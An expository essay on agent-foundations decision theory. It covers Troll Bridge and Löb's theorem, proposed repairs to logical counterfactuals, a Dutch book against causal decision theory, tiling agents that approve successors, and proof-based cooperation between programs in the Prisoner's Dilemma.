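Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* allows reasoning backwards from an action, but to a different cause. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is "A" and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. The question is what would have happened if the robot had taken action Y. If its source code is held fixed, this is a question about a world in which A returns Y, even though A actually returns X.

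Taylor previously held that there is no fact about what would have happened, only the possibilities an agent can't yet rule out when it acts and the conditionals it can prove about them. She identifies this view with proof-based choice. Its weakness is that agents who know different amounts will judge the same action differently, and she grants that it probably needs a chicken rule, which exposes it to Troll Bridge.

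Taylor more recently proposed that an agent's source code depends on its policy, the full list of what it would do after each series of observations. One program can't produce two policies, so if the robot had taken action Y, it would have had different code, perhaps "B", and would have seen B when it looked at its code. This describes a coherent world, but it makes what the robot sees now depend on what it would do later. She accepts that the change extends back in time, since the programmers must have written B and something must have led them to do so.

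This removes the need for the chicken rule. A spurious proof shows that code A doesn't take some action. An agent that would attribute the action to different code can accept the proof and still work out what the action would lead to.

In the original Troll Bridge problem, if the agent attributes a crossing to different code, it doesn't have to conclude that PA is inconsistent, so crossing looks safe. But the agent can't prove that its actual code won't cross. It needs a rule for attributing a crossing to different code rather than to an inconsistent PA, and Taylor doesn't give one. She says whether Troll Bridge is a problem depends on how one evaluates the change of code. A commenter proposed the smallest change, a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor agreed that this is one version of her idea, but warned that many ways of changing the code, such as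 inserting special cases, are "stupid" and that a troll could punish them.

Demski doubted that coherent worlds would guide actions well. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path that gives a reward of 10 and a right path that gives a reward of 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has learned, and a world containing such code might be very unlike ours. He imagined programs with built-in exceptions, such as "after N turns, go right if you have done so at most 1/N of the time", and supposed that a tenth of the worlds containing them offer enormous rewards. By about N = 10, the agent would find an exception whose world seems to offer such rewards, and it would keep going right about a tenth of the time to match that exception. Demski said he was playing "fast and loose" with how such an agent would reason.

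Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is even stranger, because it requires imagining that going right maximises the agent's utility. She thought it easier to imagine worlds in which the agent has another goal or doesn't maximise anything. But she conceded that the difficulty is close to Smoking Lesion, and that her approach would probably have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. Demski then found the idea more plausible, but still expected it to fail on his example.

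## Repairs that loosen the tie between proof and choice

An agent that proves something about its own action can act as the proof says or defy it, and both policies cause problems. Without the chicken rule, spurious proofs return and can stop the agent from crossing even a bridge with no troll. With the rule, the agent crosses if it proves that it won't, and the troll punishes it for doing so. In both cases □L implies L, so L follows by Löb's theorem.

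To escape, the agent must be able to cross for a good reason even if it has proved L. Then □L doesn't imply L, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the agent need never find a proof of L. Such a crossing could fit at a few points in the argument about the probabilistic agent. After proving L, that agent assigns probability 0 to crossing safely, so it expects −10 from crossing and stays. Some repairs accept the expectation of −10 but let the agent choose on some other basis. Others keep the agent from finding the proof, or from fully adjusting its probabilities when it does.

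### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, in the broad sense that covers any notion of counterfactuals. Demski recalls in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he resisted this for a long time because nobody could say what the correct logical counterfactuals were. He came to think that Eisenstat didn't need to specify them. Probability theory requires a person's beliefs to fit together, for example by making the probabilities of "rain" and "no rain" add up to 1, but it doesn't determine the correct probability of rain. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise leave most of them to the agent and supply only the few constraints that separate rational ones from irrational ones.

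The loosest such theory is "permissive CDT". It adds a basic conditional C(A|B), read as "if B were true, A would be true". (This C is unrelated to the C that stood for "the agent crosses".) The conditional obeys one axiom:

**C(A|B) ∧ B → A**

So if B is true, whatever would be true given B is also true. This makes beliefs about actions testable. An agent that believes the bridge would hold if it crossed can test this by crossing, and if the bridge explodes, the belief was false. The axiom doesn't constrain what would have happened if the agent had done something else. Demski allows further axioms if they are weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

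The agent takes whichever action has the highest counterfactual value. It needs no chicken rule, because these values are defined even for an action that the agent is certain it won't take, whereas a conditional expectation would require dividing by zero. A spurious proof that the ten-dollar bill is worth nothing does no harm, since the counterfactual value of taking the ten doesn't have to agree with the proof's conclusion. Demski also leaves out forced exploration, arguing that an agent that tries everything at random would eventually press a button that destroys the world. His agent experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk.

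### Where the Löbian proof stops

Demski's toy case is an agent whose counterfactual and conditional values happen to agree, at +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. We can run the Löbian argument on this agent.

1. □L. *Assumption: PA proves that crossing yields −10.*
2. The agent crosses. *Assumption.*
3. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing, if it has one, is −10. *It respects logic, so it accepts L.*
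4. Its counterfactual value for crossing is still +10. *No rule makes this value follow L.*
5. The agent crossed because +10 is greater than 0. *It chooses by counterfactual value.*
6. The troll has no bad reason to punish, so the utility is +10.

The argument would need −10 in line 6 to go through. Without it, PA can't derive □L → L in this way, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove L. Without a proof of L, nothing lowers the conditional expectation to −10, so it also stays at +10. The counterfactual and conditional expectations differ only under the supposition that PA proves L. Demski thinks counterfactual reasoning should match conditional reasoning in the real world but needn't match it hypothetically.

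This is a weak proof of concept, because an agent whose counterfactual values are fixed in advance amounts to a program that always crosses, which was never in danger from the troll. Demski's axiom also raises a difficulty that the toy case doesn't show. Suppose that the agent has proved L and is certain that crossing would yield +10. The axiom then implies that it gets +10 if it crosses, while L implies that it gets −10. An agent that respects logic must therefore assign probability 0 to crossing, yet it crosses because it acts on the counterfactual value. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite P(cross) = 0, and PA can verify the agent's certainty, □L implies L again. An agent that is slightly less than certain of the counterfactual might escape, since it could assign crossing a nonzero probability. Demski lists which axioms allow an agent to pass Troll Bridge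 as an open question.

### Is the agent ignoring a proof?

A commenter objected that if PA did prove L, this agent would be in a very odd state of mind. It would believe that it was about to cross and that crossing entails −10, yet still expect a better outcome from crossing. The commenter doubted that an agent that could set aside conclusive evidence at the bridge would use counterfactuals sensibly elsewhere.

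Demski accepted the description and called it the sacrifice that solves the problem. An agent whose expectations follow every entailment will refuse to cross, so any solution must depart from entailment somewhere. But he denied that the agent would be wrong about reality. He wants counterfactuals to match experience, so that when the agent takes an action, it sees the result it predicted. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges has good reason to expect another safe crossing, and he would trust that reason over the entailment. He considers the five-and-ten problem further evidence that entailment is a poor guide to the results an action would have. He also pointed out that the agent will never see the troubling proof, because the argument for it fails.

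The reply is convincing for an agent with a long record of safe crossings. An agent at its first bridge has only its prior to support the belief that crossing is safe. The assurance that no proof of L will turn up depends on the theory behind the counterfactual values, which has to block every route from □L to L, including the one through the axiom.

### A Dutch book against separate counterfactuals

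If an agent's counterfactual values can differ from its conditional expectations, a bookmaker can exploit the difference with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Demski first made this argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and published a more rigorous version in October 2020.

A small version of Newcomb's problem from his later post can serve as a numerical example. The small box holds 1 dollar, the big box holds 10 dollars or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. The agent believes its choice can't change what is in the boxes, and until it decides, it gives each choice a probability of one half. It therefore values the big box alone at 5 dollars and both boxes at 6. Its conditional expectations are 10 dollars if it takes the big box alone and 1 dollar if it takes both, because it knows the predictor is always right.

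Before the choice, a bookmaker offers to sell the agent a bet for 2 dollars. The bet pays 6 dollars minus whatever the boxes contain if the agent takes both boxes, and nothing if it takes only the big box. The agent isn't yet evaluating an action, so it uses its ordinary conditional expectations, values the bet at ½ × (6 − 1) = 2.50 dollars, and buys it.

**During the choice**, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 1 dollar. The agent now evaluates its actions using counterfactual values. If it took both boxes, it would expect to find 6 dollars, so the bet would pay 6 − 6 = 0. If it took only the big box, the bet would also pay nothing. Selling looks better by a dollar either way, so the agent sells.

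The agent has paid 2 dollars and received 1, and the bet itself has cancelled out. The same scheme works for any action the agent might take whose two values differ. If the conditional expectation is higher, the bookmaker reverses the bet. The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's values and probabilities, not what it will choose. The bookmaker can also make all the amounts too small to influence the choice.

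One could argue that the agent has a good reason to change its mind, because by the time it chooses, it knows which action it is taking. Demski answers that considering an action is not the same as learning that one will take it. The agent also sells the bet back in every case, so if it can foresee this, it shouldn't have bought the bet.

A stronger objection is that an agent may know its action in advance. If our agent were certain that it would take both boxes, it would be certain that the big box was empty, and would value taking both at 1 dollar, which is also the conditional expectation. The agent's value and the conditional expectation would differ only for the other action, which has probability 0, and a bet on that action is worth nothing to the agent beforehand. Demski concedes that the argument doesn't cover such actions. In *Dutch-Booking CDT* he notes that the loss is proportional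 to the action's probability, so a discrepancy is easier to tolerate when the action is less likely. He thinks realistic agents usually don't know for certain what they will do.

Alex Mennen objected that the positive probabilities might come from forced exploration. The agent's calculation then concerns what it intends to do, but the bet has value only in the rare rounds when exploration overrides that intention. Selling the bet back in the other rounds, when it is worthless, isn't a sure loss. Demski replied that a decision theory should also advise agents that don't follow it perfectly, and that CDT advises an exploring agent to accept the losing bets. This reply defends the argument as a criticism of CDT's advice but gives up the claim that every CDT agent loses money.

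Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book spread over time. Demski was unsure how much weight to give such arguments. Agents that follow either CDT or EDT can make plans they later want to abandon, though only CDT agents can be exploited in this way. Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive theory, came to accept the Dutch-book argument.

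### The restrictive theory, and what is missing from it

Although the Dutch book is a reason to keep counterfactual values equal to conditional expectations, Troll Bridge is a reason not to compute them from those expectations. Demski's "restrictive" theory is an attempt to account for both. It adds constraints that bring the two values together as the agent learns, at least when the agent gets good feedback about its choices. But the constraints must not force the values to be equal at every moment. In particular, a proof that B implies A must not force the agent to accept C(A|B), because a proof of L would then stop it from crossing.

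Constraints that do this are hard to find, and the small Newcomb problem shows why the permissive theory's single axiom isn't enough. Suppose the agent faces the problem repeatedly, and a logical inductor, the market of traders described earlier, sets the agent's counterfactual values. Some traders bet on the physical hypothesis, that the contents of the boxes don't depend on the choice. Others bet on the logical hypothesis, that taking only the big box would yield 10 and taking both would yield 1. Whenever the agent is unsure what it will do, the logical hypothesis is right about the action it takes. One would expect the physical traders to lose their money.

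They don't, because bets about the untaken action stay open. When the agent takes the big box and finds 10 dollars, the axiom settles what taking that box would yield. The agent now knows that the big box was full, and the physical hypothesis implies that taking both boxes would have yielded 11 dollars. No observation ever contradicts this. The logical traders who bet on 1 dollar have probably lost their stake for good, and the false value can persist indefinitely. Demski hasn't proved that this happens, and he asks others to check it.

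He suggests two remedies. The first is to look for further axioms that favour the logical hypothesis without bringing back the proof of L. The second is to replace basic counterfactuals with a new kind of conditional bet, in which the market refunds all stakes when the condition turns out false. In the Newcomb problem, choosing the big box would cancel all bets about taking both, so the logical traders would no longer lose on them.

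In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader bets on A given B by betting on "A and B" and hedging with a bet on "not B". A proof that B implies "not A" makes "A and B" worthless, so the conditional probability drops to 0. This is how a proof of L affects the agent's expectations. Demski wants the conditional bet to be a separate contract, so that its price needn't drop when the proof is found. If crossing never ends badly in practice, traders could keep the price of a safe crossing high.

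This means rejecting the usual formula for conditional probability, P(A and B) divided by P(B). Philosophers have questioned the formula for conditions with probability 0, where it is undefined. Demski would also reject it for conditions with positive probability, which he acknowledges is more radical. The agent would probably need the chicken rule again too, because refunded bets give no useful information about an action that the agent never takes. He doesn't think this would bring back the Troll Bridge problem. The agent could have crossed for a good reason, that the conditional contracts favoured crossing, so PA couldn't prove that every crossing results from the chicken rule.

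If an agent's counterfactuals and conditional expectations disagree about an action, trying the action might reveal a mistake worth knowing about, so a far-sighted agent has reason to try it unless it fears irreversible harm. Demski conjectured that the two expectations would converge in this way in safe environments. He was tempted to build their equality into the agent's prior, but saw that this might again make the agent refuse to cross.

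None of this is a finished theory. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considered the problem "mostly settled (modulo some math working out)" but said he hadn't concretely constructed any way out. One reader later asked whether anybody had seriously attempted the mathematics. Another sketched a theory meant to let an agent cross the troll's bridge by reasoning counterfactually, with occasional exploration to keep its conditionals and counterfactuals in agreement. That theory was not yet fully formal and had no account of learning, which the restrictive theory needs most. Neither reader seems to have received an answer in the discussion, and no complete version of the restrictive theory appears to have followed.

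### Stopping early and rolling back

One could also keep the agent from finding a proof of L, rather than change what it does with one. A commenter on Demski's original problem proposed an EDT agent with an extra action, "stop thinking about this". The agent considers this action every so often, notices that its current line of thought is likely to end badly, and stops before it reaches the Löbian proof. The extra action might also invalidate the proof, since the agent might then cross because it sensibly stopped thinking, which the troll doesn't punish. The commenter acknowledged that a more complicated proof might still work against such an agent.

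Ordinary EDT can't stop halfway, because it has no expected utilities to compare until it finishes calculating them. The idea therefore needs an agent whose beliefs improve gradually, such as one built on a logical inductor. Demski saw a timing problem with such an agent. It must stop soon because the Löbian proof is short, but its beliefs are unreliable until it has thought for a while. And if it wrongly decides that a line of thought is dangerous, it never follows that thought far enough to discover the mistake.

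The commenter's second proposal lets the agent find the proof and then roll back. The agent restores the beliefs it had before it started that line of thought, marks the path as forbidden, and searches elsewhere. If it did this whenever its expected utility fell, it would discard all bad news and become deluded. So the commenter would let the agent decide when to roll back, using its normal way of making decisions. The agent could see that discarding all bad news would serve it badly and choose a narrower rule that discards only proofs like the one at the bridge.

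Demski has several objections to rollback. If the agent restores its earlier beliefs exactly, it will think the same thoughts again. It must therefore change something, such as the list of forbidden paths, but it may be able to infer from the change what it was supposed to forget. The agent could avoid this by deciding whether to roll back using only what it knew at the earlier point. But if it can decide using only that knowledge, it doesn't need to think further and then roll back, so this fix is equivalent to stopping early.

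Forgetting can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose a predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers this scheme. An agent that never discovers it is neither rewarded nor punished. If the agent discovers the scheme and then forgets it, it no longer knows which action earns the reward, so it acts as it usually would and is punished. Rollback removes the agent's knowledge of the scheme, but a predictor that examines the agent's whole history can tell that it once knew.

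### Choosing a policy before thinking further

The method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also relies on early beliefs, but it lets the agent use everything it learns later. The agent uses a logical inductor's prices on an early day f(n) to choose a policy for using the prices of day n, when it acts. It can therefore use later information only in ways that looked good on day f(n).

This works for problems in which later knowledge would make the agent abandon a good policy. In one, a predictor looks at a digit of pi that the agent hasn't computed. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for a small payment. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent a large sum, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Once the agent knows the digit is even, paying looks pointless. On day f(n) it doesn't know the digit, so a policy of paying looks profitable and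 the agent adopts it. A slower-growing f makes the method work for digits that are easier to compute.

A slower f makes the agent rely on cruder beliefs for longer. The ideal day comes after the market's prices have become sensible but before the spoiling information arrives, and Demski offers no principle for finding it. He calls the method a dirty trick, but says it handles more problems at once than any other he knew of.

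In Troll Bridge, a slower-growing f only delays the agent's refusal to cross, if Demski's sketch of the proof is right. A constant f would avoid the refusal, but the agent would then choose all its policies with the same immature beliefs, however much it later learned. The agent also still judges its options by comparing conditional expectations, though for policies instead of actions, so a proof that crossing is bad lowers the value of every policy that crosses.

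### Looser respect for logic

An agent might prove L without fully adjusting its probabilities to match. The Löbian argument requires the agent to give a safe crossing probability 0 once it has proved L. Suppose instead that the agent's probabilities can be slightly off, so that a safe crossing may keep a probability of up to 0.01. With the usual payoffs, the agent crosses if a safe crossing accounts for more than half of the total probability it gives to crossing, which is then possible only if that total is below 0.02. So the agent could cross, but only if it thought crossing very unlikely.

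The slack helps more when the explosion does little harm. If an explosion lowers utility by only 0.000001, crossing is worthwhile as soon as a safe crossing has about one ten-millionth of the probability that the agent gives to crossing. A slack of 0.01 easily allows this, even for an agent that is nearly sure it will cross. Such a crossing needn't involve the chicken rule, so PA can't infer an explosion from □L and the agent's crossing. Slack can therefore restore the sensitivity to payoffs that the strictly logical agent lacks. The modified market described earlier, in which a rich trader keeps the price of a safe crossing high, is a more elaborate version of the same repair.

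Demski finds this kind of repair unprincipled. An agent that underprices a proved sentence gives money away to anyone who buys it, so every ordinary standard of good belief favours tying beliefs more closely to logic. A designer who improved the agent's beliefs this way would make it refuse the bridge again. The same complaint applies to an agent that assumes it will follow its proofs only 99.9% of the time because its hardware might fail. The assumption is reasonable, but it would be strange if good decisions depended on the hardware being unreliable.

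For this reason, Demski looks for agents that cross the bridge while fully respecting logic. His own proposals only partly meet this standard. The permissive theory keeps the agent's probabilities strict but loosens the link between them and its choices. The new conditional bets loosen the conditional probabilities themselves. Demski admits that his proposals could be seen as more principled reasons for a loose relationship with logic.

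### Reflective oracles and infra-Bayesianism

Two other frameworks for agents that reason about themselves don't use provability. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about the outputs of randomised programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask the oracle what the program itself will do and then do the opposite, but the oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the device as a foundation for game theory, where players have to reason about players who reason about them.

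With such an oracle, an agent can compute expectations over an environment that contains the agent itself. In one construction, the environment has a hidden state, and with a small probability ε it makes the agent explore by replacing its choice with a random action. The agent receives an observation that encodes both the state and whether it is exploring, but it doesn't know the code. To evaluate an action, it guesses a code, uses it to infer the hidden state from the observation, and then estimates what would follow the action in that state, without using the observation further. This estimate is always defined because exploration gives every action a nonzero probability. The agent adopts the code with the highest overall expected utility, and it provably does as well as any agent could in this family of problems.

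Troll Bridge is outside the family of problems this construction covers. In that family, utility depends only on the action and the hidden state, so the environment can't treat a random crossing differently from a deliberate one. The construction's inventor expected that extending the framework to include the troll would make the agent avoid crossing. The inventor suggested letting the agent explore at every step of a logical inductor's reasoning, so that if the troll punishes exploration at step n, exploration at step n − 1 would still succeed, but had not worked this out.

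The agent respects logic in one sense, since the oracle gives it exact expectations and these can't conflict with anything a sound theory proves. But the predicted failure comes from a troll that punishes exploration, not from a proof of L, so it is closer to the reinforcement learner's problem than to the Löbian argument. A remedy for it might not help an agent that has proved L.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their environment with a single probability distribution. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. Demski wrote in a 2021 post that the framework doesn't respect logic in the sense that Troll Bridge requires, and that it isn't clear how to make it do so. One of the framework's developers asked for an example in which an infra-Bayesian agent would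 do badly for this reason.

Demski had none. He said his point was that nobody knows how to pose an interesting Troll Bridge for an agent that doesn't respect logic, not that such an agent is defective. He found it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents and reinforcement learners handle Troll Bridge problems well, because they eventually discard any hypothesis that leads them to fail. But their success wouldn't explain what the correct reasoning is. A capable learner presumably does something like logical reasoning internally, and how that reasoning avoids the Löbian proof would still need explaining. The developer suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know what would come of it.

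## The same theorem in trust between agents

The agent at the bridge has to judge its own reasoning. Löb's theorem also applies when an agent has to judge another reasoner that also acts on proofs, such as a successor it builds or a program it plays a game against. The theorem stops a careful agent from approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does, but it also lets two programs cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

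### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They called this *tiling* because each agent approves the next and the pattern repeats. The most straightforward way to formalise tiling runs into the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a parent agent acts only if PA proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a child that will sort through numbered blueprints. Let Safe(n) say that blueprint n is safe to build. The child builds blueprint n exactly when PA proves Safe(n). If PA is sound, the child never builds anything unsafe, so anyone who trusts PA can trust the child. But the parent needs a proof in PA that, for every n, the child builds blueprint n only if it is safe. It might try this:

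1. The child builds blueprint n. *Assumption.*
2. □Safe(n). *The child's code builds only what PA proves safe.*
3. Safe(n). *This needs □Safe(n) → Safe(n).*

By Löb's theorem, PA proves the conditional in line 3 only if it also proves Safe(n) outright. The parent can therefore approve the child only if PA proves that every blueprint is safe, in which case the blueprints don't need sorting.

The obstacle remains even if PA proves that blueprint 7 is unsafe. The parent still has to prove that the child won't build it, which means proving that PA doesn't prove Safe(7). Since PA refutes Safe(7), that claim is equivalent to Con(PA). In models of PA where □⊥ holds, the child builds every blueprint, just as the agent at the bridge crosses in those models.

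The parent could check the blueprints itself, but then it wouldn't need the child. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle", that a theory of trust must allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. Such an agent has to rely on general facts about how the successor decides. The parent knows that the child builds only what PA proves safe, but can't conclude from this that what the child builds is safe. An agent that builds nothing still faces this problem if it plans to keep acting tomorrow, because its later self is a successor that uses the same theory.

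A fixed limit on the length of the child's proofs removes the obstacle, because PA can check the finitely many proofs within it. But harder blueprints may need longer proofs. If the limit grows fast enough with n, the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies, and the parent can approve the child only if PA proves that all blueprints beyond some number are safe.

### Successors with weaker theories

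One solution is to give each child a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA together with axioms saying that whatever PA proves about a number is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. If PA is sound, so are all these theories. A parent that searches for proofs in T₁ has the missing conditional as an axiom, so it can approve a child that searches in PA.

The parent can assume less for goals where a finite check would reveal the fault in any unsafe blueprint. PA can then prove that each unsafe blueprint is unsafe, so a proof that one of them was safe would make PA inconsistent. A parent that uses PA+1, which has Con(PA) as an axiom, can rule out that inconsistency and approve the child. The parent's theory has to be stronger than the child's, just as the agent at the bridge needs a stronger theory than the one the troll tests.

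Trust eventually runs out with this method. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a child that uses T₄, which can approve a grandchild that uses T₃, until a descendant uses plain PA and can't approve anyone this way. Starting at a higher level only adds generations. An agent could combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and then approve a child at any level it names, but the chain of approvals from that child is still finite. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although people usually build successors to do better. No agent in the sequence can approve an exact copy of itself.

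This failure is milder than the one at the bridge, where PA proves that crossing leads to disaster. In this case, PA fails to prove something good about the child but proves nothing bad about it. An agent that can accept a small risk might therefore build the child anyway.

### Trust based on expected utility

*Understanding Trust* replaces proof with expected utility. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. For example, an agent can assign probability 0.999 to "if PA proves Safe(n), then Safe(n)" without PA having to prove Safe(n). The probabilistic agent's refusal to cross the bridge doesn't contradict this, because the Löbian argument there applied to PA's proofs, not the agent's probabilities.

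The agents in the paper use versions of updateless decision theory. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses an action for one observation at a time. Using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, it picks the action with the highest expected utility, given that its policy takes that action in response to that observation.

Some of the available actions are self-modifying, meaning they change what the agent does at another observation. For each of these, there is an ordinary action that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to rewire them.

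The paper's main theorem states that, under five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to its best ordinary one. The assumptions are:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't itself self-modifying.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth the same as its ordinary twin, given that the policy already contains the response that the modification would install.
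- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** For any two observations, some pair of responses has the highest expected utility. If the agent supposes only that its second response will be the one in the best pair, whatever that is, it expects at least as much as if it knew the whole pair.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own at the second observation is also the one in the best pair.
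- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions this will produce.

The proof compares a self-modifying action m at one observation with the ordinary actions available there.

1. The value of m equals the value of its twin, given that the installed response is already in the policy. *Fine-Grained Fairness, with Limited Self-Modification.*
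2. This is at most the value of the best pair of responses, with an ordinary action at the first observation. *The twin and the installed response are one such pair.*
3. This is at most the value of the best ordinary action, given that the agent will make the second response in the best pair. *Faith in Joint Argmax.*
4. This equals the value of the best ordinary action, given that the agent will do what looks best at the second observation. *Action Coordination.*
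5. This equals the value of the best ordinary action. *By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent was already certain of the condition in line 4.*

So m is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The proof does not require the agent to know what it will do at the second observation, so it is consistent with the Vingean Principle at least in that way. The proof does not settle whether the agent might modify itself when m and the best ordinary action are equally good.

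An example from the paper shows why the agent needs some assumption about coordination. An agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that on each turn it thinks it has an 80% chance of pressing red on the other turn, whatever it does now. Red is then worth 4 dollars and green only 2, so it presses red. If it could press green and also rewire itself to press green next time, it would expect 10 dollars, so it would strictly prefer to do that. Action Coordination rules out this case because red looks best as a single choice, but pressing green twice is the best pair.

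Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and criticise their own assumptions. They consider the limits on self-modification severe but expect that later work can relax them. The proof also places one expected value inside another, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The paper doesn't construct a probability assignment that can do this.

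They also find the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax rather strong. The agent needn't know its future action, but it must value that action at least as highly as it would if it knew what the action was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. Part of the difficulty of trusting a successor is therefore handled by assumption.

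Demski and colleagues hope to ease this by giving the agent a logical inductor's beliefs, but they prove no tiling theorem for that case. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. It is also unclear what counts as an observation when beliefs change because the agent has thought longer. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions on the inductor would be enough.

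In *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes letting the agent's estimate in line 3 fall short by some amount ε. By the same chain, the agent can then gain at most ε by modifying itself. The aim is for this error to average out to zero as the agent learns.

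The theorem doesn't apply to Troll Bridge, because the troll violates the fairness assumption. Suppose the troll punishes only crossings caused by the chicken rule, and the probabilistic agent can rewire itself the day before to cross without consulting its probabilities. It expects +10 if it rewires itself and −10 if it crosses unmodified, so it prefers to become a different kind of agent. Fine-Grained Fairness requires the two values to be equal. *Understanding Trust* treats a decision theory that recommends switching to another as in some sense inconsistent. But the paper also calls it unfair to punish agents for the details of how they think, so this failure counts against the agent only if one accepts the troll as a fair test.

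### Programs that cooperate by proof

Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") cooperates if it proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what happens when DupocBot plays its copy. Each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect the proof search to be circular and both to defect.

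Let φ be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", and suppose first that the search has no limit.

1. PA ⊢ □φ → φ. *If PA proves φ, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates.*
2. PA ⊢ φ. *Löb's theorem.*
3. Both programs find a proof of φ and cooperate.

Since DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, φ is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence. The programs don't need to be identical. If two differently written programs follow the same rule, let φ be the statement that both cooperate. A proof of φ gives each program the proof it is looking for, so □φ again implies φ. An older program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a trivial difference in the code makes it defect.

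In both this argument and Troll Bridge, a sentence is provable because its provability would make it true. L is the claim that crossing ends badly, and proving it makes the agent avoid crossing, whereas φ is the claim that the programs cooperate, and proving it makes them cooperate. The reasoning also runs in different directions, from crossing back to a successful proof search in Troll Bridge, and from a successful search forward to the action it causes in line 1 here.

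DupocBot also avoids the parent's difficulty, because it acts on its proofs without having to prove that they are reliable. If its logic is sound, it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it.

### Limited searches and failed searches

Duclaux and colleagues confirm in their proof system that DupocBot cooperates with its copy whenever k, the limit on the length of its proofs, is large enough. They also solve the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout.

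Their proof system treats the two actions symmetrically. An axiom makes one of them the number 0 and the other 1, without specifying which is which. Exchanging the actions in a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Each statement becomes the other when the actions are exchanged, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate with an opponent that defects, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. The argument depends on the symmetry of the system, so it doesn't automatically carry over to one that fixes "cooperate" as 0.

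They also show that a cautious rule can go wrong. DIMCID is a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If it proves this sentence, it defects, which makes the sentence true because its "if" part is false. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that the sentence has a proof within the limit, provided that the limit is large enough. DIMCID therefore defects against everyone, even a program that always cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* had claimed in an example that DIMCID would cooperate with such a program. The proof is spurious in the same way as the one in the five-and-ten problem, with cooperating in place of taking the ten-dollar bill.

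Other pairings are harder because one program has to prove that another's search fails. Consider a program that searches for a proof that it defects against its copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved a falsehood, which a sound system can't do. So the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects is true but has no proof within the limit. Proving that a search fails can therefore take a longer proof than the search allows.

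This affects DupocBot when it meets CupodTrollBot, a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot because it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and finds none. DupocBot has to prove, within the same limit, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. If it can, both cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it. Whether it can depends on the unsolved question of how long a theory's proofs of its own limited consistency have to be. Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 of the 78 pairings in a collection of twelve programs and show that the other nine depend on this question.

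The same question affects PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition lets it take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. An unlimited PrudentBot can search for the second proof in PA+1, where Con(PA) helps it show that an opponent's search in PA fails. A PrudentBot with limited searches can only move to a larger limit instead, and it is still unknown whether it cooperates with its copy at a common limit.

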